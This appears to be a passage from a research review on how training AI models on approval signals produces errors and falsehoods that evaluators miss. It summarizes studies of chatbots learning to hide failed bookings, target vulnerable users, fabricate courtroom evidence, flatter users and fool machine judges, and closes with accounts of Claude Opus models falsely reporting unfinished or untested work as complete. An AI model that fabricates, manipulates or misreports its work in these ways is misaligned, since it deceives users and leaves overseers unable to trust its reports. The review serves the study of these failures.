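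Reviewers' errors in judgment can be enough on their own to lead them to reward the wrong plan. The reasoning behind the optimizer's curse applies to planners as well as to single plans, so reviewers overrate the planner they rate highest at least as much as they overrate the one whose plans are truly best. Some of this extra overrating may be harmless. For example, reviewers might underrate the best planner's work because they don't notice its safety margins, while the top-rated planner might put extra effort into pointing out its own. But some may come from flaws that make a plan look better than it is. The argument implies that training pushes toward planners that reviewers overrate, but not how strongly.

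The push to mislead could be weak if true answers are easier to defend. A model with the full passage can support a right answer with several real quotations that agree with one another, but it has to select quotations carefully or invent them to support a wrong one. Even a reward model without the passage might then tend to score right answers higher, and accuracy could rise. Nobody has measured this with a model that has the passage and a reward model that doesn't.

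Giving reviewers more documents might not close the gap between them and the model, because they may lack skill or time rather than information. Elasky and colleagues studied judges that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In one pairing on visual puzzles, the judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and assessed answers from a model that solved 62.5%. Reviewers of a superhuman planner would probably face this kind of gap. But Elasky and colleagues did not train the stronger model on the judges' verdicts, so their study can't show whether the model would have learned to exploit them.

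### An experiment that would separate the two

A direct test would give a modern model the full passage in every condition. Researchers would first train one copy on correct answers, to confirm that it can learn to answer, say, 90% of the questions correctly. They would then train two more copies on approval, one using a reward model that has the passage and the other using one that doesn't. The starting model, prompts, output limits and amount of training would stay the same, and several runs of each condition would show how much the results vary by chance.

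People would then judge the outputs under the same conditions as in Wen and colleagues' study, and the researchers would again compare the miss rate on questions that every version got wrong. They would also count the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, which Wen and colleagues' miss rate left out. Those cases matter most for a planner, because the model's earlier answers show that it could do better.

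If misleading errors depend on the model not knowing the answer, accuracy should rise even when the reward model lacks the passage, and reviewers should miss errors about as often as they do with the copy trained on correct answers. If the reward model's lack of the passage is enough to cause misleading errors, the copy trained with that reward model should turn more right answers into wrong ones, and reviewers should accept more of those wrong answers. Further runs could check a random share of the training outputs against the truth and, among those checked, reward only the correct ones. Varying that share would show how large it must be for the effect to disappear.

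The test would need many more questions than the original study used. Researchers would need nearly 400 wrong outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 50% at the usual 0.05 significance level. A model that is right 90% of the time would have to answer nearly 4,000 questions to produce that many wrong outputs. The same experiment on plans would be harder, because someone would first have to establish which plans were flawed.

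## Training models to persuade people or please users

The experiments described so far rewarded a model for answers that a judge accepted as correct. Companies also train models on signals that don't measure correctness, such as users' thumbs-up clicks, and researchers have trained models to change people's minds. In experiments with such signals, falsehoods usually became more common, though the size of the increase varied widely. These experiments often used language models in place of people.

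### A shopping assistant that could see the answer

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated online shop. Each customer chose among three products and needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, which the customer couldn't see. A larger language model played the customers, deciding what to buy and then picking the better of two conversations. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons in place of human ratings for RLHF.

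The same group examined the trained chatbots in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). They prepared 3,600 scenarios in which the chatbot's table listed the required feature of the cheapest product as present, as absent or as not specified. Another model then read the chatbot's replies and recorded what they said about the feature. These are the results for a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B:

| Feature in the chatbot's table | Replies claiming the product has it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
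|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the share of replies that matched the table fell from 71% before training to 44% after. Inability can't explain the drop, because the chatbot had been right more often before, so this is substitution. The chatbot also had the facts while its evaluator did not, a combination missing from the question-answering experiments.

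But the shop differs from those experiments because a customer is disappointed to hear that no product qualifies, so a true answer can win less approval than a false one. When the question is about a story, neither answer is more welcome than the other. The shop results therefore don't settle what a question-answering model would learn if it could read the whole story and its reward model couldn't.

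Liang and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot had lost track of the facts. They asked it separately whether each product had the feature and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their *Bullshit Index* takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the chatbot's beliefs and the claims in its replies. It is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

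The chatbot's replies also contained more of four kinds of misleading language:

| Kind | Meaning | Increase after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | 39.8% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a definite claim | 26.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% |

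Meanwhile, the share of replies that earned the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On two sets of questions from outside the shop, the four kinds of language increased by only 4% to 10%.

In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Before RLHF, the chatbot correctly named the two models that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". The chatbot didn't mention that its table gave no filter type for that model.

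These labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims. OpenAI's o3-mini model assigned them. When 1,200 people judged a sample of replies, they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. The model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of language. In a further study, 300 people saw the model's reasoning first and agreed with it about 90% of the time, but the reasoning may have swayed them.

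### Rating advice after the purchase

*RLHS* attributes the problem to the timing of the ratings. A customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims affect that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a second set of chatbots on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They call this *hindsight simulation* because a language model supplies the outcomes, so no real purchases are needed.

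Let *U*(*s*, *z*) be the customer's benefit when the facts are *s* and the conversation has left the customer in state of mind *z*. The two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

- immediate rating: the average of *U*(*s*, *z*) over the facts the customer believes in, *b*(*s* | *z*)
- hindsight rating: the average of *U*(*s*, *z*) over the facts in the simulation, *P*(*s*)

A false claim can raise the immediate rating by changing *b*, but it can't change *P*. The chatbot can therefore raise the hindsight rating only by leading the customer to a better decision. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

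Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people, each of whom shopped in one of ten scenarios. The participants chose questions from a menu, received replies the chatbot had written in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
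|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for buying a product that lacks the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. On average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better to buy nothing, yet they were initially as satisfied as the other group.

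Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is good evidence that timing matters, because timing was the main difference between the two chatbots' training and real people made the decisions. The method works less well when consequences take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect over many stages. A plan could fail years later for a reason that the simulation leaves out, and hindsight ratings would still reward the plan.

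### Feedback from users

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 on such ratings over several rounds, again using language models to simulate the users.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it, so the chatbot learned to do that.

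The researchers designed the simulated users to reward these replies, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often real users would. In a more informative variation on the drug-use setting, Williams and colleagues made only some of the users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had the rest reward good advice. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and give harmful advice only to them. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations with such a chatbot would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

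Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the chatbot's harmful behavior. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round had little effect on it but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

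OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but it did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

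This is the clearest case here of approval misleading a developer about a real product. It is weaker evidence about errors, since OpenAI describes the model's manner and doesn't report how often its answers were false. OpenAI also changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, a remedy that resembles hindsight ratings.

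### Rewarding a change of mind

A model trained to persuade is rewarded when someone's belief moves in a chosen direction, whether or not that direction is right. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. It makes three speeches to a larger model that plays the juror, which gives a probability of guilt after each speech. Any evidence the prosecutor cites that isn't on the list is fabricated, so inventions are easy to identify.

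The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability of guilt minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It was instructed to be honest. The researchers trained on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100. With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10% probability of guilt, training raised a four-billion-parameter prosecutor's average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By the end of training, nearly all trials with the stubborn juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who started at 50%.

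These jurors were unusually easy to deceive because they couldn't see the list of evidence and were told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. An attentive person would have noticed some of the fabrications. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

Wei and colleagues tracked 42 persuasion techniques. Misrepresenting evidence and inventing it were among those most strongly associated with a shift in belief, but so was logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest techniques. Not every fabrication was intended to deceive. When the researchers asked the models whether claims they had invented were true, later versions were worse at recognizing the inventions, and they did worse still when asked in the middle of a trial.

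Wei and colleagues compared several remedies:

- **Instructions and examples.** They gave the prosecutor a list of forbidden techniques, and in some runs first trained it on speeches that used none of them. This reduced misconduct at the start, by up to 45%, but the benefit faded during training. The prosecutor's written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the rules before its speech broke them.
- **Practice at spotting fabrications.** The prosecutor became almost perfect at telling real evidence from invented evidence. It went on using forbidden techniques about as often as before.
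- **Penalties.** The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 forbidden techniques that appeared in a trial. Three violations would cancel even the largest possible shift in belief. Penalties reduced forbidden techniques by more than half, though they did less against distortions of the evidence than against bullying the juror.

Combining instructions, penalties and honest examples written by a stronger model worked best. It cut the use of forbidden techniques by 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 61% for one with eight billion parameters. It also made both prosecutors more persuasive than penalties and instructions alone did.

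The same language model acted as juror, imposed the penalties and counted the violations in the final results. Some of the improvement could therefore come from violations that the model missed. People checked its verdicts on only 30 trials and agreed with 95% of those verdicts.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of persuasion training on real people in a much larger experiment. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional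 fact-checkers on a sample.

To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. For two Llama models, this method, called best-of-n selection, increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For models that companies had already trained extensively, it increased the average change in opinion by less, about 0.6 points.

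The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that false ones helped. So the reward favored replies with more claims, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong.

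This side effect can still be large. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would produce 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. Conversations in the experiment averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made its claims 4.89 points more accurate, but the model was not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy fell when the researchers instead selected each reply for how persuasive it was predicted to be.

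### When an opponent argues back

In all of these experiments, the model argued alone. *Debate* adds a second model that argues for the opposite answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models each defended one of two possible answers over several rounds, and a judge, either a person or a language model, chose between them. Judges chose more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive.

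A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose a judge believes an answer is right with probability *p*, and measure that belief in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An adviser with skill *k* adds 1.5*k* to the log odds when arguing for a right answer and *k* when arguing for a wrong one. With a single adviser, the judge starts skeptical, at −2. In a debate, the judge starts neutral, at 0, and the opposing arguments partly cancel, leaving 0.5*k* in favor of the right answer.

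| Skill | Single adviser: right answers accepted | Single adviser: miss rate | Debate: right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 88% |

A more skillful single adviser gets almost all of its answers accepted, including the wrong ones. In the debate, most of the debaters' added skill cancels out, and the rest favors the correct answer.

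This depends on the truth being easier to defend. If arguments for right and wrong answers were equally strong, the judge would do no better than a coin toss at any level of skill. The size of truth's advantage is uncertain. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which single language models argued for true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their initial answer, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims did relatively worse only against people who were already confident of the truth, and only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and correct. Truth also had a smaller advantage when models argued than when people did, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general.

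Nobody contradicted the models in those conversations. An opponent who knows the facts could point out that a quotation isn't in the story or that a product lacks the feature, which could give the truth a larger advantage than it has with a single adviser. The opponent also needs a reason to defend the right answer, which the debate format ensures by assigning one debater to each answer. If both sides were defending flawed plans, or neither had noticed a flaw, the judge would gain much less.

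Later studies also found benefits from debate. Kenton and colleagues, whose mathematics model learned to trick its judge, report that training with debate reduces reward hacking. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models.

### Which signals reward convincing falsehoods

Training directly encourages falsehoods when they score higher than the truth. In the shop, booking service and courtroom experiments, telling the truth often lowered the model's score because the product lacked the feature, the booking had failed or the evidence was weak. The political persuasion experiment didn't reward false claims as such, and accuracy fell by only about two points. It also involved less optimization, choosing among a dozen or so replies while the others retrained the model, so either difference could explain the small effect.

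The evaluator must also be unable to recognize the falsehood before giving a verdict. The simulated customers, travelers and jurors all lacked the information they needed to check the model's claims. None of these studies gave the evaluator that information while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear how much of the increase in falsehoods came from withholding it.

The evidence is clearer on what weakens the incentive. Delaying the rating until the outcome was known helped real shoppers. In the courtroom, penalties reduced misconduct, while instructions and better knowledge of the facts did little without penalties. Each successful remedy added something the original evaluator lacked: the outcome of a purchase, an auditor with the list of evidence, or an opponent who had read the story. The evaluator would still reward a falsehood that none of these exposed.

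## Whether errors learned against one evaluator also fool others

A developer trains a model against one evaluator on a fixed set of tasks, and other people then review its work on new tasks. The model's errors are shaped to win those reviewers' approval only if something it learned carries over to both the new tasks and the new reviewers. If it has only memorized which wrong answers the evaluator accepts, its errors on new tasks will be incidental, and the new reviewers will catch them at the usual rate for such errors.

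Some of what the model learned in Wen and colleagues' experiment carried over, since its programs passed tests that reviewers wrote only afterwards. Later experiments, mostly with machine judges, give a better idea of what kinds of learned behavior carry over to other evaluators.

### Memorized answers

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. There were 814 training runs, each using 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, five language models not much larger than the trained ones, a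 much stronger model, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers had chosen.

Lenient judges accepted some wrong answers, and the models learned to give those answers. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that was effectively random, so there was no pattern to learn. After the model was trained against it, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorized individual errors that the grader accepted, mostly when a question came up again. A planner that seldom sees the same task twice would have less opportunity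 to do this.

Correct verdicts didn't carry over much to new questions either. Training with the answer key or the much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred than training with no outside grader. A grader can only favor answers that the model already gives, and the model has to answer new questions without it.

Yue and Vance compared several kinds of grader error by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

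| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers picked at random | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers that judges in general accept | 26% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

The more an error depends on something visible in the question or the answer, the more often it also fools other evaluators. Even the 26% in the middle row is largely due to the form of the answers and the kind of question.

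### Twelve verdicts about former states

The last row of the table covers correct answers that a grader rejects. At their normal setting, the judges accepted so many answers that the models learned to answer every question. The researchers made the judges stricter to teach the models to say "I don't know". At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely.

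Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about capitals of former states, but this judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused to name, so it had not forgotten most of them.

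To check that the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Across three runs of each kind, the results ranged from 0% to 13% and from 79% to 100%, respectively.

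The models' refusals also exaggerated differences in how often their judges rejected answers. Of the capitals that Llama knew, one strict judge rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day countries. The model trained with that judge refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

Training with strict judges concentrated models' refusals in a few categories. A developer watching the usual statistics would not have noticed, because the total was nearly the same as with equally strict but random rejections. Models trained with the judges refused to answer 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and the model's refusals by kind afterwards.

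Adding judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers even though they came from different companies. A majority vote of five rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the resulting models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before.

The harm here is mostly refusal, and answering "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Yugoslavia doesn't mislead anyone. In a plan, the equivalent could be an omission. If reviewers had rejected a few good plans because of their large safety margins, a planner might stop proposing such margins, and later reviewers would have to notice that they were missing. This is a guess, because the experiment used small models, answers of a few words and machine judges. The researchers tried to test for a similar pattern in open-ended requests but couldn't, because the judges' rejections didn't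 cluster by category.

### The form of an answer

The form of answers carried over to new questions almost as well as the treatment of categories. When a grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Such a change in form isn't always harmful. One judge led Llama to answer in full sentences, and Llama then correctly answered about a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

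A falsehood can also spread to new questions if it fits any question. In one run, a smaller model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence after training, and its judge accepted it. That run lacked a penalty that kept most of the other models close to their original behavior. Without the penalty, training changed between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions, so the finding that particular wrong answers don't spread to other questions depends partly on the penalty.

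### Wrong solutions that fooled other judges

Zhou's experiment, in which a small model trained on its own verdicts about its solutions to school mathematics problems, seems to point the other way. The wrong answers became more convincing on problems that the model had never trained on, and to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Miss rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
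| The original model (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| A larger model of the same family (Qwen3-14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the panel. The panel's miss rate after training averaged 65% over three runs. Using the panel's approval as the reward made the problem worse. The model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the miss rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

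The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Yue and Vance's models answered in a few words, which left little room to sound persuasive, while Zhou's model also briefly explained its reasoning. After training, its wrong solutions that the judge accepted were shorter and neatly structured but contained arithmetic mistakes. Zhou argues that the model was therefore not relying on superficial tricks. But a model can also learn a neat structure once and apply it to any problem, which it can't do with a particular wrong number. The training methods differed too, so this is only the most likely explanation.

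The effect doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, its wrong answers became more convincing in three of five runs. In those three runs, a Qwen judge also accepted more of the wrong answers.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against judges that reason before giving a score. With enough training, the model learned writing patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

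### Plausible explanations

An explanation can persuade a judge even if its writer wasn't trained to be convincing. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this using 14 models that can interpret images as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and the researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that AI models tend to misdescribe, and 96 of the proposed answers were wrong.

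| Shown with the answer | Miss rate | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, without clearly improving their ability to tell the two apart. The gain on right answers nearly offset the loss on wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points even though the miss rate rose by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

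The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats and compliments, but on average they worked no better than a plain justification. Packing an argument with information, a technique that Cai and colleagues adapted from Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiment, worked about as well as threats. Generic text that didn't refer to the question made judges slightly less likely to accept an answer, so an explanation had to support the specific answer to persuade them.

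Explanations written by a second model had almost the same effect as those by the first, and the same judges tended to be the most susceptible. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly by themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. On the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

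Cai and colleagues tried adding different one-sentence instructions to the judge's prompt. Two were most effective. Compared with explanations alone, telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and telling it to determine its own answer first increased it by 13%. The effects varied widely between judges, with the conservative instruction raising one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowering another's by one point.

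Zhou found a much larger benefit from answering first. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Cai and colleagues told their judges to output only a verdict, so those judges never wrote down an answer, which may be why the instruction to answer first helped less.

This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the mathematics problems. On programming problems, the smallest judge usually wrote wrong solutions, and answering first made its judgments worse. Reviewers of a planner much better than themselves would be in a similar position to that smallest judge.

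### Blind spots that judges share

A manner that wins over one judge will win over others more easily if they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having judges choose the better of two responses. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information is

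*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For ten judges built from five small open models, *r* was about 0.21, so their votes contained about as much information as 3.5 independent votes. The formula does not measure how accurate a majority vote will be.

More capable judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. For two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

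Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Mixing strong judges with weak ones made a bigger difference, since the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. But the weak judges made many errors, and a vote of the three strongest models was slightly more accurate than a vote of the mixed group.

Judges share blind spots partly because they tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked wrong answers they agreed with as correct. Judges with different designs may still share blind spots. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a faster and cheaper kind of automatic judge.

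### From machine judges to people

There is much less evidence about whether errors learned against machines also fool people. The most direct evidence comes from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues' *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that a small verifier model would accept, while repeatedly retraining the verifier to judge solutions better. As training continued, people with limited time became less accurate at checking the sneaky model's solutions. The sneaky model's reward had come from the verifier, so what it learned about fooling the verifier also worked on people.

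But Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded wrong solutions, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training on a judge's approval would have this effect. Tests with humans are still scarce, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), which builds on the same idea, leaves them to future work.

People and language models make some of the same reasoning mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes problems where changing a single word makes both fail. For instance, both could work out when soup gets warmer, but did poorly when the soup was on a table and the right word was "colder". *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped with fallacies predicted by a theory of human reasoning, and that the overlap was correlated with the models' capability. These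 studies tested problem solving, not reviewing. But if people, like machine judges, tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves, both would tend to miss errors that come from shared fallacies.

People and machine judges can also both accept a false account of their own earlier choice, though under different conditions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant praised the accuracy of a reply that called Lucifer a planet. Wu also gave fifteen language models a similar false reminder, and nine accepted it at most 1.5% of the time. For some, this low rate depended on having their earlier reasoning in context. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose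 from 1.5% to 51.7%.

In other cases, people catch errors that machine judges miss. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI, but a machine judge rated the human reviews 310 and those by GPT-5.2 2,490 on a chess-style rating scale. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two machine judges shared about two thirds of their errors and jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. A model trained on these judges' approval could learn errors that human reviewers would catch. But both studies used human verdicts as the standard, so they couldn't detect errors that people and machine judges both miss.

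This evidence suggests that a style of presenting work, or a habit of avoiding some kinds of work, is more likely to fool a new reviewer than any particular falsehood is. A model can attach a neat, specific explanation to almost any answer, and such explanations sway judges that had no part in training it. New reviewers should therefore help against falsehoods that only the original evaluator believed, but much less against a style that most reviewers trust.

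## Errors in the work and errors in the account of the work

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to copy 40,000 customer records to a new database and check that every record arrived intact. The agent's script drops any record with an accented letter in the name. The agent compares the first 100 records, finds nothing wrong, and reports that it has moved and verified all 40,000.

The dropped records are an *error in the work*, a fault in what the agent did or left undone. The assurance that it verified every record is an *error in the account*, a false or missing statement in what the agent tells others about its work. An engineer who counts the records in both databases will find that some are gone, but a manager who reads only the report is unlikely to find out, because the agent didn't disclose that it stopped after 100.

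Either error can be incidental or approval-shaped, regardless of which kind the other is. The bug in the script is probably incidental, since nobody selected it for escaping notice. But if the developer trained the agent on ratings from people who read its reports and preferred those claiming complete success, the false assurance is approval-shaped. Errors in an account can also be incidental. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which an agent added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported a total of 14.

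A reviewer might read only the agent's report and approve the work unless the agent admits a problem. If agents disclose a share *d* of the flaws in their work, this reviewer's miss rate is 1 − *d*. The miss rate can therefore change a great deal while the quality of the work stays the same.

### Overselling by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes many errors of this kind, mostly from working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that one task could pause while others ran, and to make it possible to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model also added no interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests still passed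 because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said no.

In another case, an AI ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI reported that the task was done. Opus 4.5 also stopped early on large tasks and made excuses, such as claiming to be short of time when it had no time limit. Greenblatt tried letting it stop only after it output a sentence promising that it had completed a checklist, but it sometimes output the sentence without completing the checklist.

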